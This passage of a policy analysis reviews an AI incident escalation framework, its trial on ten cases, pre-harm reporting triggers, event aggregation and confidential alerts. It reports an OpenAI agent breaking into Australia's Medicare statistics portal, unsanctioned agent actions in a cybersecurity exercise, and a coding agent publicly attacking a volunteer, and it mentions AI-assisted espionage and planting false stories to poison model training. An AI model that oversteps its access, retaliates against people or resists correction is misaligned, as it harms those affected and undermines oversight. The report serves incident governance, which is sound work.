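Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible criteria, drawn from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance, and kept eight. An assessor works through the eight in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" calls for an international response, "alert" provides information or support, and "discard" means no international response is needed, though a national authority may still act.

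| Criterion | What follows |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a causal factor? | If not, discard. If the evidence is too weak to tell, keep the case provisionally and investigate |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | If not, discard |
| 3. Has an immediate trigger occurred? | If so, escalate without waiting for harm |
| 4. Is the event part of a pattern? | If so, assess the related events together |
| 5. Has severe harm occurred in a recognised category? | If it reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale, escalate |
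| 6. Does containing the event, or responding to its spread, require other countries? | If so, escalate. Some cross-border cases lead only to an alert |
| 7. Does irreversible harm have consequences abroad? | If so, escalate |
| 8. Did a near miss or hazard reveal a weakness that other systems may share? | If it could have led to severe harm, alert. Otherwise, discard |

They then tried the criteria on ten documented cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard.

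| Case | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | They targeted critical infrastructure in several countries |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate | Many smaller harms added up across borders |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | The pattern crossed borders and included deaths |
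| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated content | Escalate | The linked events caused severe combined harm |
| A related network planted false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | The harm was severe, international and hard to reverse |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Researchers found it before attackers did, but other platforms may share the weakness |
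| A coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work | Alert | The harm was limited but could become severe if many agents did the same |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military use was out of scope |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a violent user | Discard | AI might have revealed the danger but didn't cause it |

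In the ricin case, the accused was a qualified doctor who already knew some toxicology, and there was no public evidence of help from an AI model. If investigators had confirmed such help, the case would have been escalated immediately, even though the police stopped the plot. Discarding the case fits awkwardly with criterion 1, under which assessors provisionally keep a case when AI's role is unclear. Gomez and colleagues ask whether suspected weapons cases need a "hold for investigation" status. These cases do need one, and it would be very close to a watch signal.

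The case about police concerned a user who later carried out a school shooting in British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, and the company closed the account. It didn't alert the police because the conversations didn't meet its threshold for a credible and imminent risk. Gomez and colleagues discarded the case because ChatGPT might have helped detect the attacker but was not known to have caused the attack. If the model had encouraged the attacker, the case would have received a full assessment. This boundary is sensible for a framework about harm caused by AI, but it doesn't settle when a company should warn the police about a dangerous customer.

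The trial is more useful for finding unclear rules than for measuring how often the framework gives the right answer. Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results themselves. They accept that other assessors might decide differently and recommend exercises with outside participants. The two Russian cases also overlap, since one is part of the other.

Some of the reasoning is also inconsistent. The written criteria exclude no field of use, yet the military case was discarded as out of scope. The combined harm from the Grok images is enough to escalate the case in one passage, but in another the harm never reaches level 4 and the case escalates only because it crossed borders. All ten cases also involve events in the outside world, so they provide little evidence of how the criteria would apply to an ambiguous test result inside a company.

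### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Gomez and colleagues would require immediate escalation, without confirmed harm, when three conditions hold together:

1. There is little time to intervene.
2. Severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts.
3. No single organisation can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself.

They name three kinds of event that qualify. The first is when a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is when someone has taken the weights of a model that would make misuse significantly easier, and nobody has confirmed that the copies are contained. The third is when a developer can't confirm that it can correct a system or shut it down.

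The precedent is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations of 2005. Countries must always notify the WHO of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other events, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours, even if it hasn't confirmed the cause.

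A fixed list saves time because nobody has to argue about severity during an emergency. It works well for smallpox, which a laboratory can identify. "Expert-level help" with a weapon is much harder to recognise, and two specialists could easily disagree about whether the same conversation contained it. A list for AI would therefore need worked examples that developers and authorities had agreed in advance.

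When the consequences are uncertain, Gomez and colleagues start from the worst case. They define D as the share of the damage that can't be undone, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent), and estimate it separately for stopping the process, regaining control, restoring the technology and restoring society. They base the first decision on the highest value of D consistent with the early evidence. For stolen weights, D for regaining control would start at 1, because the developer can't shut down a copy it can't find. It would fall only if investigators showed that they had recovered every copy.

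This approach draws on Arrow and Fisher (1974), a paper in environmental economics. If an action may do permanent damage and better information is coming, keeping the option to choose differently later has value in itself. Reporting early keeps that option open because an unnecessary report can be withdrawn, whereas the spread of stolen weights during a month's delay can't be undone.

However, most watch signals won't meet all three conditions. In the earlier worked example, the chance of a dangerous capability was 33% after the positive screening test, and the developer could still restrict the model. Immediate international escalation would be excessive in that case, although a quieter warning might not be.

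### Combining small events

Several minor events may together reveal a serious problem. Gomez and colleagues would combine events that share a root cause and happen close together.

| Shared cause | Example | Time window |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Two products use the same faulty model | About 30 days |
| Contextual | Different companion chatbots affect the same group of users | About 60 days |
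| Capability | Models from different companies develop the same harmful behaviour | About 90 days |

The assessor then judges the severity of the combined harm. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a rule like this, though EU financial firms must already combine related computer failures over six months. The framework's time windows are longer for causes that take more time to notice. It can still fail to combine related events, because it has no way to reopen an expired window when new evidence links two older events.

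Combining reports can also confirm a propensity that no developer could confirm alone. Suppose three developers run the same test on similar models, and each sees one dangerous act in 500 runs. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, each developer would have to leave its signal open, as in the earlier example. Combined, the three acts in 1,500 runs give a 95% interval from about 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 170, which is entirely above the threshold.

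The calculation is misleading if companies report only when something goes wrong. If another twelve companies had each completed 500 runs without a dangerous act, the total would be three events in 7,500 runs. The interval would then range from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 860, and the signal would stay open. Whoever combines the reports needs the number of runs from every company, including those that had no dangerous acts.

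A single developer can reliably match only technical causes, because it can't see other developers' records. Finding the other kinds of pattern requires a central body with access to every developer's records. Even that body may miss a hostile state's campaign. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian operations, which had produced no signal in any developer's systems.

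Some harms are constant, and reporting every week that they exist would achieve nothing. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors such as signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track fraud against a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. A sudden rise in a chatbot harm would then trigger a report. But companies first need to measure the same thing in the same way, and someone outside them should decide what level is tolerable.

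### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days after the break-in.

Most of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the break-in, at least 44 days after it happened. The government then waited another 10 to 40 days to be told, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. A shorter reporting deadline would have reduced only the wait after discovery. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies that monitor their agents poorly more time to report than companies that monitor them well, so reporting deadlines need to come with a duty to monitor.

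A 15-day limit like California's might not have produced an earlier report, since OpenAI would have met that limit if it discovered the break-in on or after 26 August. A 72-hour limit would have required a report by 3 September. But the American laws probably wouldn't have applied to an event like this one. Entering a statistics portal doesn't by itself kill or injure anyone, so the event would qualify only if it involved the kind of deception that California's law describes.

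Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, the break-in would deserve at least an alert if the same weakness could have let an agent into patients' records. It might also form a pattern with the unsanctioned actions during AISI's cybersecurity exercise, if both came from the same tendency in different companies' models. Those actions came on 28 July, 40 days after the break-in and within the 90-day window. Nobody could have connected the two in July, because OpenAI hadn't yet discovered the break-in. From August, an authority that knew about both could have assessed them together.

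The portal's operator needed to know most urgently, because it could have checked what the agent took, saved its own logs and closed the gap. None of this depends on whether the event counts as severe, so a developer should tell the owner of an affected system as soon as the developer has good reason to believe that its agent gained access.

### Confidential alerts

Early reports have drawbacks. Many will be false alarms, and a public false alarm may frighten customers or damage a company that did nothing wrong. Attackers can learn from a detailed report how to repeat what happened, and lawyers may use it against the company that wrote it. An authority that receives hundreds of weak reports may overlook an important one.

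A confidential alert to a competent authority reduces most of these harms, so it can have a lower threshold than a public finding. Pauker and Kassirer's formula for deciding when to treat a patient can be used to calculate both thresholds. In an invented example, a warning does 19 units of good if the danger is real, and a needless confidential alert does 1 unit of harm. The developer should then send the alert whenever the probability of danger is above 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. If a needless public warning does 10 units of harm, the threshold for going public is 1 / (1 + 1.9), or about 34%. At 33%, the developer with the positive screening test should alert the authority but could reasonably decide not to warn the public. The threshold for a public warning would be lower if the public could do something useful with it, such as installing an update.

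Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, makes a similar recommendation for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Technical staff would have to report a capability well before it reached the level at which the project must pause. She also proposes an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, the system that American agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one. Companies and regulators could copy the principle, though they lack the single chain of command that a government project would have.

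The first alert can be short. Under NIS2, an organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An AI developer could likewise begin with what it saw, how confident it is, who might be affected and what it will test next. It could send the steps of a working attack only to the people who have to fix the flaw.

To reduce the fear of lawsuits, lawmakers could borrow from aviation, where international rules require investigation and reporting without punishment. The protection should cover the act of reporting but not the reported failure. Otherwise, a careless company could escape responsibility by reporting its failure. Employees need protection too, because a manager may decide not to report an awkward result. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting staff raise concerns through a representative who keeps their identity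 secret.

Overload is harder to avoid, since a low threshold is meant to produce more reports. An authority can manage if it dismisses weak signals quickly, as European drug regulators do. It also needs specialists who can tell a serious hacking result from an ordinary one. A government that can't pay for them should start with a short list of events that developers must always report, and lower the threshold as its capacity grows.

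An authority that receives a confidential alert might do nothing, and nobody outside would know. The confidentiality should therefore have a time limit. After six months, for example, the authority could either publish the alert with dangerous details removed or explain to an independent reviewer why it must stay secret. It should also regularly publish how many alerts it received and how many led to action.
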